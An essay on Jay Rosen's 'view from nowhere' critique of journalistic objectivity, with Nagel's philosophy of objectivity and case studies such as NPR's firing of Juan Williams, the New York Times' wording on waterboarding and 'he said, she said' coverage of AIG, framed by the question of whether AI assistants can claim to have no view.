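# The "view from nowhere" critique of journalistic objectivity and what it implies for AI assistants

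## What newsroom objectivity asks, and what Nagel meant by the view from nowhere

The phrase "view from nowhere" has two uses that are easy to confuse. The philosopher Thomas Nagel, who made it the title of a 1986 book, meant a description of the world that does not depend on where in the world the describer stands. Objective understanding, in his account, moves toward such a description but cannot fully reach it. The press critic Jay Rosen borrowed the phrase for his well-known critique of journalistic objectivity, where it refers to some journalists' claim that the public should trust them because they have no view. AI assistants can also present themselves as having no opinions. Whether Rosen's critique applies to them depends a good deal on what journalists meant by objectivity and what Nagel argued.

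The phrase appeared in the *New York Times* in October 2010, in a report on the dismissal of Juan Williams, a news analyst at the American public radio network NPR. On the Fox News programme *The O'Reilly Factor*, host Bill O'Reilly had asked Williams about the idea that the United States faced a dilemma with Muslims. Williams answered that he got worried and nervous when he saw people in "Muslim garb" on a plane. He also warned O'Reilly against blaming all Muslims for extremists, just as nobody should blame Christians for the Oklahoma City bomber. Two days later, NPR gave notice that it was ending his contract because the remarks had "undermined his credibility as a news analyst" (NPR, 2010).

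In Poynter's *NPR Ombud*, NPR's media correspondent recounts a call in which the network's chief executive, Vivian Schiller, told him that she objected to Williams repeatedly voicing strong personal opinions, and that what he had said about Muslims was not really the issue. Her memo to member stations made this a rule of the job: "News analysts may not take personal public positions on controversial issues." Rosen quoted the memo in PressThink's *NPR News Analyst* (2010), along with the sentence from the *Times*, which said that Fox, by renewing its own contract with Williams, had shown a preference for "point-of-view" over "view-from-nowhere" polemics. The *Times* was using the phrase in Rosen's sense, and nobody at NPR had claimed to see the world from no position in it.

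The rule proved hard to apply. NPR had already moved Williams from correspondent to analyst because he took clear positions on television and in newspaper columns, and it had let him keep appearing on Fox for years. The ombudsman, Alicia Shepard, counted 22,769 complaints. *NPR executive Ellen Weiss resigns in the wake of firing Juan Williams* (Rainey, 2011) reported that an outside legal review found no pressure from donors or interest groups, but that the board had concerns about the speed and handling of the dismissal. The head of news resigned, Schiller lost her 2010 bonus, and the board called for a committee to update the ethics code and for policies to make sure managers applied it consistently.

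### The newsroom norm

In *The objectivity norm in American journalism*, the historian of journalism Michael Schudson (2001) writes that the norm requires reporters to separate facts from values and report only the facts. They must keep a cool tone, represent each leading side of a political controversy fairly, and deliver the news without commenting on it, slanting it or shaping its formulation in any way. The demand not to shape the formulation is hard to take literally, since reporters have to choose their words. Partisan reporters, by contrast, present the facts from a party's perspective, though they typically reject inaccuracy as firmly as anyone.

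For much of the nineteenth century, American newspapers were ordinarily partisan. As late as the 1890s, a typical Republican paper would describe its own party's rallies as "monster meetings" and often leave out the Democratic ones. When Adolph Ochs took over the *New York Times* in 1896, he promised news "without fear or favor", a line that popular histories often repeat. In the next paragraph he committed the paper to sound money, low taxes and limited government, and that year he marched in a campaign parade.

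Two popular explanations of the change are the telegraph, which rewarded terse factual prose, and the profit in selling to readers of both parties. Schudson doubts both, with fairly good reason. The best data on the telegraph come from a study of Wisconsin papers. The share of campaign stories that came by wire rose from zero in 1852 to 47 percent in 1880 with no fall in measured bias, then jumped to 89 percent by 1884, when bias dropped sharply. If the wire forced neutral prose on editors, bias should have fallen during the first rise too. 1884 was also an unusual year, because several prominent Republican papers abandoned their party's candidate. As for profit, daily readership grew from 3.5 million to 33 million between 1880 and 1920, fast enough to reward almost any style, and the papers with the highest circulation were loudly partisan. Even a better version of either explanation would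 account only for a habit of neutral writing, not for why journalists began to condemn colleagues who broke with it.

Schudson dates the moral rule to the 1920s. Editors wanted to keep junior reporters in check. Reporters wanted some of the prestige of science and a way to set themselves apart from the publicity agents who had multiplied during the First World War. The newspaper editors' new national society adopted a code at its first convention, in 1922–23, requiring news reports to be "free from opinion or bias of any kind". The columnist Walter Lippmann gave the ideal its most careful form when he asked journalists for a unity "of method, rather than of aim". In his version, a reporter may have any number of opinions, as long as the way of testing a report does not depend on them.

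The body now called the Society of Professional Journalists borrowed the editors' code in 1926 and wrote its own in 1973. Its *Code of Ethics*, as revised in 1987, described objectivity as "a standard of performance toward which we strive" and added that members honoured those who achieved it. The society's *Code of Ethics* (1996) dropped the word, and gave journalists the duty to seek truth and provide "a fair and comprehensive account of events and issues". In *Journalists struggling to find The Truth*, the former *Times* reporter Linda Greenhouse (2011) took the deletion as a sign that the profession no longer shared an understanding of what objective reporting was, if it ever had. She may be right, but her interpretation seems removed from the debate at the time. Alicia Shepard (1996), who later fielded the complaints at NPR, covered the vote in *Moving Against Speaking Fees* and reported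 little opposition. The arguments in her article are about speaking fees and enforcement, not objectivity.

The norm of objectivity outlasted the word, as Juan Williams's experience showed. Greenhouse cites an editor at the *Columbia Journalism Review* who thought nothing had replaced objectivity as the dominant norm. Michael Schudson disagrees in *The Revolution in News That Nobody Named*, arguing that both the practice and the ideals of American news changed dramatically from the late 1960s. The society has since revised its code again. In October 2026, 93 percent of voting members approved changes that address, among other things, how journalists' own experiences and assumptions can influence their work, according to SPJ Colorado Pro Chapter's *SPJ revises its Code of Ethics as journalism faces new challenges* (2026).

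### Nagel's method of stepping back

Thomas Nagel (1979), in *The Limits of Objectivity*, set out much of the argument of *The View from Nowhere* in three lectures at Oxford, seven years before that book. The lectures are not about the press, and they define objectivity as a method of understanding, not as balance between parties. For Nagel, it is primarily beliefs and knowledge that can be objective. A truth is objective only derivatively, because someone can come to understand it by this method.

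In Nagel's method, a person reaches a more objective understanding of something by stepping back from their present view of it and forming a new conception, whose subject matter includes the old view and its relation to the world. The old view becomes an appearance, which the person can confirm or correct using the new conception. They can then repeat the process.

An office on a winter morning can illustrate Nagel's idea, though the example is not his. Ben has sat at his desk since eight and finds the room cold. Ana has just cycled in through the snow and finds it warm. If Ben steps back, he stops thinking simply "the room is cold" and thinks about a room with two people in it, one who has been sitting still for hours and one who has just been cycling. His first view is now something for him to explain. He can step back again by considering that human skin reacts partly to how fast it loses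 heat, which is why the metal leg of the desk feels colder than the wooden top when both are at the same temperature. He has now stepped back from Ana's view as well as his own, and is treating human feeling in general as one imperfect way of measuring temperature.

Nagel's main example of the method at work is what he calls the physical conception of objectivity, which develops in three stages.

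1. We realise that things cause our perceptions by acting on our bodies, which are themselves part of the physical world. The air in the office acts on Ben's skin, and his feeling of cold is the effect.
2. We realise that the same properties have effects on other things too, and can exist when nobody perceives them. The air that chills Ben also moves the thermometer on the wall, and would do so at midnight with the office empty. So the true nature of the property must be separable from the feeling, and need not resemble it.
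3. We try to form a conception of that true nature which is independent of how it appears to us or to any other kind of perceiver. The temperature of the air becomes the average energy of its moving molecules.

At the third stage, the description leaves out what philosophers call secondary qualities, such as felt warmth, colour and taste. It keeps only structure and quantity, which a creature with no sense of temperature could understand as well as Ben does, so long as it could reason and do mathematics. Nagel calls the world described this way centreless, because no position in it is special, and also in a sense featureless. He credits the philosopher Bernard Williams with an excellent account of the same idea, which Williams calls "the absolute conception of reality".

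### Why the physical picture leaves something out

The third stage succeeds by setting appearances aside, which was right for physics. But the inquiry began with Ben feeling cold. The finished description includes molecules, skin and nerves, but not what the cold is like for him. Because his feeling was also part of what happened in the office, the physical description is not a complete account of it. Nagel adds that the mental work of forming the physical conception also seems to resist physical analysis.

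Some philosophers respond by insisting that the missing item must be physical after all. Nagel answers with a warning about false objectification, borrowed from Nietzsche, that people sometimes think stepping back has improved their understanding when it has not. Suppose Ana points to a thermometer that reads twenty degrees and tells Ben that he is therefore not cold. The reading is accurate, and it might correct another of Ben's beliefs, such as that the heating has failed. It does not correct his report of how he feels, because it measures something else. Ana might make the more sophisticated claim that Ben's feeling cold is nothing more than his tendency to reach for a jumper. Nagel thinks this is the same mistake. The objectivity of physics has been so successful that philosophers try to make everything fit it, and he finds the resulting theories of mind extremely implausible.

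Nagel still wants an objective understanding of minds, but of a kind that suits them. He thinks our ordinary concept of other people's minds already contains the beginnings of one. Ben can think of his own chill as one of many experiences in the building. Ana can think about it too, by imagining it, without turning it into a fact about molecules. Each of them then understands several points of view as points of view, without putting anyone's at the centre. Nagel believes the idea can go well beyond what humans can imagine. By observing animals that have a sense we lack, we might work out how the qualities of that sense are structured.

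Nagel says that even with a complete theory of a cockroach's sense of taste, we would still not know exactly how scrambled eggs taste to the cockroach. The same is true of Ben, to a lesser degree. Ana can know a great deal about his morning, but she can understand how his chill feels only as far as she can imagine it from his point of view.

This leaves three options: deny that the part which escapes is real, give up on objectivity, or accept that reality includes more than objective understanding can capture. Nagel dismisses the first as absurd and chooses the third. Any objective conception, if it is not to be false, "must include an acknowledgment of its own incompleteness". Objectivity is still worth pursuing because it remains the only way to learn what there is beyond how things appear to us. He says that giving it up because it cannot be complete would be like giving up axioms in mathematics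 for the same reason.

Nagel introduces the words "from nowhere" in the lecture with a further puzzle. A full description of the office could include Ana, Ben and everything each of them feels, yet Ben could read all of it without finding the fact that he is Ben. The puzzle is how a conception of the world from nowhere within it can include that fact. Nagel tries to make room for it by arguing that each person contains an "objective self", which can step back indefinitely but ordinarily looks out at the world through one particular life.

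### Two reviewers' doubts

The critic who reviewed the 1986 book for The New York Review of Books was not persuaded that there is a deep fact here. An objective description of the universe would also leave out which moment is now, and the fact that it is now ten past four does not seem remarkable. Perhaps "I" and "now" are just words that work in a peculiar way. The critic also doubted the argument about experience. Someone might learn every fact about Paris from books and still be surprised on first going there, yet nobody concludes that the inventory of the world needs an extra item called the subjective side of Paris. The point about "now" seems stronger, because what surprises the visitor to Paris is an experience, so a defender of Nagel can say that the example is another case of the thing in dispute. Neither objection undermines the method, since Ben would still learn something by stepping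 back, whatever the right theory of the word "I" is.

Bernard Williams, in *A Passion for the Beyond*, admired the book but questioned one of its central sentences, "reality is not just objective reality". Taken at face value, the sentence divides what exists into objective things and everything else. But Williams pointed out that for Nagel, objectivity is a style of understanding, not a way in which some things exist. To understand an experience or a thought objectively is to describe it from outside and give it no privileged place. This looks right, and the lectures support it, since Nagel says there explicitly that objectivity is just one way of understanding reality. The point matters for the argument about journalism because, if Williams is right, "objective" describes how somebody arrived at an account, rather than a kind of topic or person, and it comes in degrees.

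### Nagel and the newsroom

The newsroom norm tells reporters to leave values out, but Nagel argues in the second lecture that stepping back can lead to better judgments of value. If Ben wants the office heating turned up, stepping back means treating his discomfort as one person's, to weigh alongside Ana's comfort and perhaps the bill. The result may endorse his original wish or overrule it. Either way he ends up with a view about what the office should do, so this kind of detachment doesn't support the idea that the most objective person is the one with no conclusions.

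Nagel and NPR take similar positions on the incompleteness of objectivity. During the row over Juan Williams, Schiller called it "sophomoric" to deride objectivity as a lie of omission, according to the notes to PressThink's post. She granted that journalists have opinions and that none of them is impartial, but held that the most impartial work possible was still a worthy goal. Nagel argues in much the same way about axioms. But he also wants the account itself to admit that it is incomplete, whereas NPR's rule kept the analyst's own position off the air. This difference doesn't necessarily mean that Nagel refutes NPR, since he was writing about minds and physics, and a rule against stating one's views is not in itself a claim to have none. Rosen holds that in practice the rule works as such a claim, by advertising "the agendalessness of the journalist". Donna Haraway and Sandra Harding,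 among others, go further than Nagel and hold that all knowledge comes from a position.

The question now applies to AI assistants, which answer political questions among others. An assistant can't vote or embarrass an employer with remarks on television, as Juan Williams did on *The O'Reilly Factor*, so "I have no view" may sound more believable coming from it than from him. But people make choices at every stage of building an assistant. They select the text that the underlying model learns from (the training corpus), shape its responses by training it further on chosen examples or on ratings of its answers (fine-tuning), and write the standing instructions it receives before the user's first message (the system prompt). These choices may give an assistant a standpoint, meaning a position made up of interests, assumptions and prior choices from which it answers. Whether they do is close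 to the question Rosen put to newsrooms.

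## Rosen's first charge: a claim to have no view hides editorial choices

Rosen had used the phrase since 2003, but he explained it most fully in *The View from Nowhere: Questions and Answers*, which he posted on his blog, PressThink, in November 2010, three weeks after NPR dismissed Juan Williams. He was then a professor of journalism at New York University. For him, the view from nowhere is first a bid for trust, in which journalists advertise that they have no view. It is also a defence against the accusations of bias they expect, usually from one political party or the other. Finally, it is an attempt to win universal legitimacy, an authority that people who openly take a position supposedly can't have.

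A journalist can do all of this whether or not they get the facts right, so Rosen's criticism doesn't apply to much of what people call objectivity. In the same post, he supports grounding claims in facts that others can verify and accepts that reality exists independently of our descriptions of it. He also endorses stepping back from one's own view, as Nagel describes.

Rosen therefore changed the meaning of the phrase he borrowed from Nagel, from a goal worth working toward to a claim that a journalist can make without doing any of the work. Someone who knew the phrase only from press criticism could easily and mistakenly suppose that Nagel was defending what Rosen attacks.

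### How a news report claims to have no view

Rosen argues that newspapers claim to have no view through their style, since they don't normally say so outright. He made this argument in PressThink's *Objectivity as a Form of Persuasion* (2010), addressed to Marcus Brauchli, the editor of the *Washington Post*, after the reporter and blogger Dave Weigel resigned from the paper. Rosen called objectivity as the American press practises it "a system of signs". Reporters write "he said" instead of "I think". They leave out adjectives, avoid characterising things they easily could, and report disputes without resolving them. These habits suggest to the reader that the account contains only what happened.

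Every act of journalism involves judgment. Even a photographer has to decide what goes in the frame. Suppose a reporter writes that the council voted 5–4 on Tuesday to close the town library. The sentence contains no opinion, but the reporter picked this vote out of a dozen that evening, wrote "close" where the council's papers say "consolidate", and didn't mention the protest outside until the sixth paragraph. Another reporter could have made all three choices differently without getting a fact wrong.

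Rosen had often heard journalists concede that nobody can be totally objective and then reaffirm that they try to keep their opinions out of their reporting. He thought this position was unstable. Readers who notice the judgments in a report will want to know where they come from, and a journalist writing in this style can't tell them. As mistrust grows, editors may take it for a demand for even more objectivity, and trying to meet that demand makes the problem worse. Rosen compared the result to a "death spiral" and described how it would work, but he gave no figures to show that it was happening.

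Rosen told Brauchli that editors should worry about whether a report is well grounded in reporting. He wasn't asking for more opinion in the news. A journalist's authority starts from having been there, or having checked, when the reader couldn't. A well-grounded report can reach a conclusion or leave it to others.

### "Harsh interrogation"

One of Rosen's main examples is a choice of words. After the attacks of September 2001, the CIA used waterboarding, which makes a prisoner feel that they are drowning, on terrorism suspects. American newspapers had been writing about the practice for a century under names such as the "water cure". *Torture at Times* (Desai, Pineda and colleagues, 2010), a paper by Harvard students, searched the four American dailies with the highest circulation and classified 668 articles by how the newspaper described waterboarding in its own voice. On the news pages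 of the *New York Times*, 44 of 54 articles from 1931 to 1999 called it torture or implied that it was. From 2002 to 2008 only 2 of 143 did so, and one of those was about Chile. Softer descriptions, such as "harsh" or "aggressive", rose from none to 65.

The students called this a shift away from nearly a century of practice, but judging by their own figures, the wording may have depended less on the decade than on the nationality of the interrogators. Only 10 of 84 *Times* articles called the water cure torture from 1901 to 1925, a period that includes the American war in the Philippines, where US soldiers used it. The paper also used the word much more often when another country was responsible (28 of 33 articles) than when the United States was (16 of 208).

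In a reply quoted by The American Prospect, a *Times* spokesman said that senior Bush administration officials had insisted the practice was not torture, and that "when using a word amounts to taking sides in a political dispute", the paper generally gives readers the information to decide for themselves. The spokesman said the paper had described waterboarding vividly and pointed out that international covenants and American tradition denounced it as torture. The paper's editorials and columnists did call it torture, which the spokesman called "appropriate for the opinion pages", according to Gawker's *New York Times Not Quite Sure What Torture Is*. The American Prospect also reported that the executive editor, Bill Keller, called the study "somewhat misleading and tendentious". He had a point about the numbers. The students put articles that quoted somebody else calling the practice torture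 in a separate category, so the figure of 2 in 143 doesn't show how often *Times* readers came across the word.

Critics replied that the *Times* had taken a side anyway. Salon's *Bill Keller's self-defense on "torture"* (2010) argued that the newspaper did so by dropping its usual term when the administration objected. A defender might answer that "harsh interrogation" is neutral, because waterboarding is harsh whether or not it is torture. Newspapers likewise write "killing" before a murder trial ends, and nobody thinks they are denying that it was murder.

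That defence would be fairly strong if the *Times* had always used the more general term. But it had a settled word for the practice, applied it to other governments, and dropped it when officials of its own government disputed it. A reader who saw "torture" in a report about one country and "harsh interrogation" in a report about another would reasonably conclude that the two had done different things. Writing "torture" meant saying that the officials were wrong, but writing "harsh interrogation" also meant taking a position, because it treated their objection as a good enough reason to suspend the paper's ordinary usage. An editor would have to argue for that.

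The word "torture", unlike "harsh interrogation", exposed the paper to the accusation that it sided against an administration. Rosen argued in PressThink's *What I Think I Know About Journalism* (2011) that the softer phrase was no more objective and merely seemed to offer "more protection against charges of bias". Salon and others still accused the paper of bias for using it.

In August 2014, a new executive editor, Dean Baquet, changed the policy. Reason's *The New York Times Discovers Word 'Torture' in Its Dictionary* reported his explanation that the facts had been "murky" when the first revelations came out and that the word had a specialised legal meaning. Now that nobody was facing prosecution, he said, the argument had moved on to whether the techniques worked. The paper's usage had already shifted by then. HuffPost's *Torture and the Times* had reported a count by the group ReThink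 Media, which found that over two years the *Times* used "torture" 60.4 percent of the time and a euphemism otherwise.

Murky facts are a good reason for caution about what happened in a particular cell, but a weaker reason to avoid the word "torture" for waterboarding in general, a practice the paper said in 2010 it was describing vividly. Under Baquet's new rule, the *Times* would write "torture" where "we know for sure that interrogators inflicted pain" to get information, according to Democracy Now!'s *New York Times to End Avoidance of Word Torture*. This was better than the old rule in at least one respect, because it depended on what the interrogators did rather than on whether the word was politically disputed. Under the old rule, a government could change an editor's decision by disputing the word.

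### Finding someone else to say it

Reporters can also get their own views into print by calling somebody at a think tank who will say what they want to tell the reader. In his 2011 post, Rosen quoted a remark that described this as "laundering my own views". Boing Boing's *Jay Rosen* (2011) attributes the remark to Peter Goodman.

Some forty years earlier, the sociologist Gaye Tuchman had watched a reporter do much the same while she was observing work at a daily newspaper, as she recounts in *Objectivity as Strategic Ritual* (1972). A group of dignitaries had gone to see a federal prosecutor to demand action over the killing of black students in Orangeburg, South Carolina. Afterwards the reporter asked a priest in the group for his reaction. The priest said that they were extremely concerned, and that it was regrettable to answer them without regard for the emotion that killings arouse.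 The reporter asked if he meant that he was displeased. The priest said there had been unnecessary harshness, glanced at a friend, and settled on the word "rudeness". The reporter later told Tuchman that he had done the interview to get those statements, so that he wouldn't have to call the prosecutor rude himself.

Tuchman called such procedures a strategic ritual. She used "ritual" to mean a routine that people often have to follow although it has little or only indirect relevance to its goal, and she called it "strategic" because it heads off criticism. Reporters face deadlines, editors who may reprimand them and the risk of libel suits. They often can't show by press time that everything in a story is true, but they can show that they followed the procedure.

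One such procedure she identified is to present conflicting claims. If a senator says that the United States is behind the Soviet Union in developing a certain missile, a reporter cannot check the claim before the paper goes to press. But he can ask the defence secretary, who says that the senator is wrong, and print both statements. Stanford Magazine's *The Ethics of Election Coverage* quotes her explanation that this counts as reporting facts because journalists treat "X said A" as a fact "even if 'A' is false". Rosen's complaints about "he said, she said" reporting start from the same habit.

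Another procedure is the use of quotation marks. Tuchman observed a young reporter who was impressed by a rally against the Vietnam draft but knew that his editors disapproved of it. He filled his story with admiring phrases from the speeches, in quotation marks but mostly without the speakers' names. He agreed with every phrase, and his editors praised his work. The ritual hid his opinion from his editors as well as his readers. Tuchman thought the editors would have stopped sending him to demonstrations if they had noticed it.

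Reporters were also supposed to put the most important facts first, and this gave them the most trouble because they couldn't attribute the choice to anyone else. The same reporter opened his story on the rally with the size of the crowd and the number of draft cards torn up, which he considered the hard facts. A rival paper opened with an incident of violence, and he called its report biased. The rival would presumably have said that the violence was the hard fact. Either could defend the choice only by appealing to news judgment, meaning experience and common sense, which is what a critic of the story would be disputing.

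Tuchman also recorded a case in which common sense led editors astray. During the 1968 primaries, an editor cut a line in which a political writer, whom she calls White, said that President Johnson was getting scared in New Hampshire. Another editor defended the cut. He argued that no president who controlled his party would have trouble with a little-known senator, and that White had written nonsense before and had even bet that Johnson wouldn't be a candidate that November. Johnson withdrew from the race in March. The editor who defended the cut supported Eugene McCarthy, the senator running against Johnson, so his judgment came from what he thought everybody knew about presidents, not from party loyalty.

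Tuchman allows that the procedures can be useful, since a ritual may also be the best means known to its goal. Her example of a ritual is the nineteenth-century doctor who bled feverish patients, and some of the newsroom's habits look better than bleeding. When a landlord said that workmen were repairing the boiler in a freezing building, an editor went there, found nobody working on it, and added this to the story. A more senior editor then asked for more quotations from tenants, partly for fear of a libel suit. More witnesses would protect the paper and also provide better evidence. Rosen could accept both steps, since they improve the reporting. By contrast, the interview with the priest added no evidence about the prosecutor's manners beyond what the reporter had drawn out of the priest, and it misled readers about whose idea the criticism was.

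### What journalists treat as open to debate

Some editorial choices are harder to see than the choice of a word or a quotation, because they concern what journalists treat as a dispute at all. To describe these choices, Rosen drew on a doughnut-shaped diagram in *The Uncensored War*, press scholar Daniel Hallin's 1986 book on Vietnam coverage. PressThink's *Audience Atomization Overcome* (2009) explains the diagram's three regions.

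- The hole is the sphere of consensus, which contains what everyone supposedly agrees on, such as that Lincoln was a great president. Here journalists don't feel obliged to present opposing views.
- The ring is the sphere of legitimate debate. It covers elections, legislation and whatever else the main political actors recognise as an issue, and this is where balance and objectivity apply.
- Outside the ring is the sphere of deviance, for people and views that journalists and the political mainstream consider unworthy of a hearing. Journalists ignore them or present them as unacceptable.

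The newsroom norm therefore applies only to the ring and can't be used to decide where the ring's edges are. John Q (2023), in *The meta-view from meta-nowhere*, describes this using the Overton window, the range of opinions that a society currently treats as acceptable. He takes Rosen's view from nowhere to mean treating every position inside the window as equally valid. A journalist could do that perfectly and still depend on their own or someone else's judgment about which positions belong inside.

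Rosen calls that judgment a political act and thinks journalists often make it without noticing. He quotes Leonard Downie, a former editor of the *Washington Post*, on how stories reach the front page: "We are not allowing ourselves to think politically." Rosen believes him and thinks this is the problem. If the producers of the NBC programme *Meet the Press* invite a correspondent from the Christian Broadcasting Network but never Amy Goodman of the left-wing programme *Democracy Now!*, they have made a decision about who belongs in the national debate. Rosen suspects they often couldn't give a plausible reason for such a decision. The diagram also fits the wording of the torture stories. The word "torture" was a matter of consensus when a foreign government used waterboarding, but the *Times* treated it as a matter of debate once American officials objected to the word.

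Rosen's main example is the Iraq war. He argues that political journalists treated the Bush administration's case for invasion as consensus and its opponents as deviants, when a case for war should always be open to debate. He doesn't measure the coverage, and Daniel Weintraub, a *Sacramento Bee* columnist who otherwise liked the post, called this part a "flawed conventional wisdom". Hallin mostly agreed with Rosen about Iraq. In a reply that the University of Southern California republished, he said there was good reason to criticise journalists for ignoring critical views. But he thought that their own or their bosses' fear of public opinion was one of the strongest forces constraining them. If so, the boundaries of debate may owe less to journalists' hidden views than to pressure from the audience. Hallin added that there was no longer one set of spheres, since Fox and MSNBC each had their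 own.

### Unavoidable choices and misleading denials

Rosen claims that journalists can't avoid making choices and that they mislead the public when they imply they haven't made any. The first claim is easier to prove, and Tuchman and Hallin supply plenty of evidence for it, but it isn't enough to support his charge. It applies equally to a reporter who declares every opinion they hold, since that reporter also has to choose a story and a first sentence. The other side has also already granted it, as Schiller did when she defended NPR's rule. In 2011 Rosen himself rejected the idea that the trouble with objectivity is that "no one can be totally unbiased", and said the mistake was to equate being trustworthy with not taking sides.

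A concession in Rosen's November 2010 post supports the same conclusion. He allowed that the issue barely arises when a journalist reports a fire, even though such a report involves many choices. An editor has to decide that this fire is news and last week's wasn't, and the reporter has to decide whether to open with the family or the traffic. If unavoidable choices were enough for the charge, it would apply to fire reports as much as to political ones. It doesn't, because readers would seldom dispute the choices in a fire report or think differently of the report if they knew about them. The charge therefore depends on the second claim, which has force only where the hidden choice would matter to the reader.

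This makes the charge narrower than it first appears. It is strongest in the case of the priest, where readers would form a false belief about where a criticism came from. It is also quite strong for the wording of the torture stories. The *Times* did explain its policy when asked, but it misled readers by saying that avoiding the word was a way of not taking sides. With the spheres, journalists may not be denying a choice, since they may not know they have made one. Readers can still conclude that a view has no serious supporters when journalists just didn't invite them.

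The second claim also depends on how readers understand the style. It misleads readers who take "he said" and the missing adjectives as a promise that the report contains no judgment, but it may not mislead those who see them as conventions, like a judge's robe. Rosen quotes with approval a passage that makes this claim harder to defend. In it, James Poniewozik, a critic at *Time*, wrote that disclosing reporters' votes would expose a "sham of neutrality", and then added "which few believe anyway". If few readers believe the sham, it can still irritate them and erode their trust, but it doesn't deceive many of them.

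Even where a claim to have no view does deceive readers, it doesn't follow that reporters must announce their politics, which is roughly the remedy Rosen and Poniewozik favour. The *Times* could have told its readers in 2004 that it was dropping a word it had long used, and why, without saying how any of its reporters voted. This would have been a form of reticence, which means declining to state a view without claiming to have none. It would have met the first charge almost completely, because readers would have known about the choice and could have argued with it.

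## Rosen's second charge: the claim rewards standing between two sides

A newspaper could be open about every choice it makes and still make some for bad reasons. Rosen's second charge is that reporters who ask for trust on the grounds that they have no view come to prefer stories that make them look neutral, and that these stories are often less accurate than others they could have written.

The argument is that readers can't see what a reporter thinks, so a reporter who wants credit for having no side has to show it on the page. A good way to do that is to quote two opposed parties and stand between them. Working out which party is right takes time and knowledge, and the party that comes off worse may accuse the reporter of bias, which is awkward for someone who claims to have no view. So the reporter has a reason not to say which party is right, even when the evidence clearly favours one.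 Politicians and companies can learn this and make sure there is always a second side to quote.

In *He Said, She Said Journalism* (PressThink, 2009), where he makes much of the argument, Rosen attributes this mostly to routine. He doesn't suppose that anyone in a newsroom plans it.

### The AIG story

The post began with a story about the insurance company AIG, which the US government had been rescuing since September 2008. AIG's Financial Products division had sold credit default swaps, a form of insurance on financial instruments, and these had gone badly wrong. In April 2009 Maurice "Hank" Greenberg, who had run AIG until 2005, told a congressional hearing that the company's management had failed, not its business model. The night before, AIG had sent reporters a three-page "fact sheet" attacking him, according to ProPublica's *AIG Versus Greenberg*.

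The *New York Times* covered the quarrel under the headline "Ex-Chairman of A.I.G. Says Bailout Has Failed". Rosen read it at breakfast and recognised what he calls "he said, she said" journalism, which has five conditions:

1. There is a public dispute.
2. The dispute makes news.
3. The reporter makes no real attempt to assess the clashing claims.
4. The means to check at least some of the claims exist, but the reporter doesn't use them.
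5. The symmetry of two sides making opposite claims puts the reporter in the middle.

The story clearly met the first two conditions. Greenberg also said he would have reduced or hedged AIG's exposure to the swaps when its credit rating fell in 2005. AIG called his assertions "implausible" and "not grounded in reality". The *Times* printed both statements and left readers to choose between them, which met the third and fifth conditions.

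In the fourth case, Rosen asked Ryan Chittum, who wrote about the business press for the *Columbia Journalism Review*, whether this was the best the *Times* could do. Chittum said no in CJR's *NYT's False Balance on AIG Ex-CEO Greenberg* (2009), citing a series the *Washington Post* had published the previous December. Greenberg, AIG's former CEO, had created its Financial Products division in 1987 and approved the division's move into credit default swaps in 1998. He was still in charge when AIG wrote half of its $80 billion in swaps on securities backed by risky mortgages.

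This evidence gives readers good reason to doubt Greenberg's claim that AIG's problems began after he left. It doesn't show what he would have done about the swaps if he had stayed, and no reporter could have looked that up. It also doesn't clear his successors, since he and they could both have managed the company badly. The *Times* could have explained this in a paragraph without declaring a winner.

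Without the fourth condition, Rosen would be blaming reporters for not settling questions that nobody can answer. When Marc Ambinder of *The Atlantic* asked him about disputes where the truth is hard to find, Rosen (2010) agreed that setting out two accounts is sometimes the best a reporter can do, but thought the reporter should then tell readers that it is hard to know what happened. That is a conclusion about the evidence, and it is useful because readers given two quotations without comment can't tell whether the reporter couldn't find out or didn't try.

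### Why reporters keep writing this way

Rosen argues that the form survives because it solves problems for reporters. It is quick, so when a screaming fight breaks out at a city council meeting just before the deadline, a reporter who has no idea who is right can still write the story. It also requires little knowledge. An Associated Press reporter covering an official study of ethanol's effect on food prices can call ethanol's supporters and critics for reactions without knowing enough to judge between them.

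Quoting a source without judging the claim also lowers the reporter's risk, as Tuchman had found. A reporter who writes "Rumsfeld said, erroneously" has to be right that the then defence secretary was wrong, while one who only quotes him doesn't. Chittum's observations fit this explanation fairly well. He found plenty of sharper reporting in the *Times* business section, but thought reporters were more likely to make such judgments in a section-front story, where they had more space, than in a short item on an inside page.

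The form has also done readers some good. Scott Rosenberg, who was about to publish a book on blogging, commented under Rosen's post that the form forced reporters to give at least a little space to views they disagreed with. This mattered most when readers had few other places to hear those views, and Rosenberg thought it was less needed by 2009. But a reporter can provide this benefit by quoting the other side and still check what both sides say.

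Rosen believed the form was in decline because bloggers and rival journalists could now find earlier coverage in minutes and show what a reporter had left out, so it no longer offered the same protection. But he also warned that newsrooms with fewer staff might rely on it more. The second forecast was more accurate in at least one case. Margaret Sullivan, then the *Times* public editor, had repeatedly urged the paper to tell readers that the fraud voter ID laws are meant to stop hardly ever happens. In *STUDY*, a count for the liberal watchdog Media Matters, Torres (2015) found that in the year after Sullivan's last public request, 60 percent of the paper's stories on the subject left claims of fraud unchallenged, a higher rate than in the previous two years. The count covers one subject at one newspaper, and Media Matters is not a neutral source. Still, if Rosen's first forecast was right,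 the form should have declined early here, because the facts were easy to find and the paper's own critic was complaining in public.

### Taylor's refuge and the phony mean

Rosen took the idea of refuge from Paul Taylor, a former political reporter at the *Washington Post*. In his 1990 book *See How They Run*, Taylor admitted to being squeamish about sharp judgments, so he looked for the halfway point between the best and the worst that anyone might say about a person or policy and wrote the story "straight down the middle". He acknowledged his motive: "Yes, I am seeking truth. But I'm also seeking refuge."

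Taylor also defended aiming for the middle, which he thought probably brought him close to the truth more often than a partisan or ideological compass would have. The risk is what Rosen calls the "phony mean", a midpoint that journalists treat as the truth without evidence.

Suppose a city is considering free bus travel. Opponents say it will cost $100 million a year, supporters say $20 million, and the city's auditor estimates $30 million. A reporter who takes the midpoint between the two sides will suggest about $60 million, twice the auditor's figure. Measured against that figure, the opponents' estimate is $70 million too high and the supporters' is $10 million too low, so the midpoint is too high by half the difference, or $30 million. The midpoint is exactly right only if the supporters' estimate is too low by as much as the opponents' is too high.

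If A raises its claim to $180 million, the midpoint rises to $100 million, even though the evidence hasn't changed and the auditor still says $30 million. The figure A claimed last week now looks moderate. Each extra million that A claims raises the midpoint by half a million, and A risks nothing as long as nobody checks. To bring the midpoint back to $30 million, B would have to claim that free buses will save the city $120 million a year. Splitting the difference therefore rewards whichever side exaggerates more and gives the other side a reason to exaggerate too.

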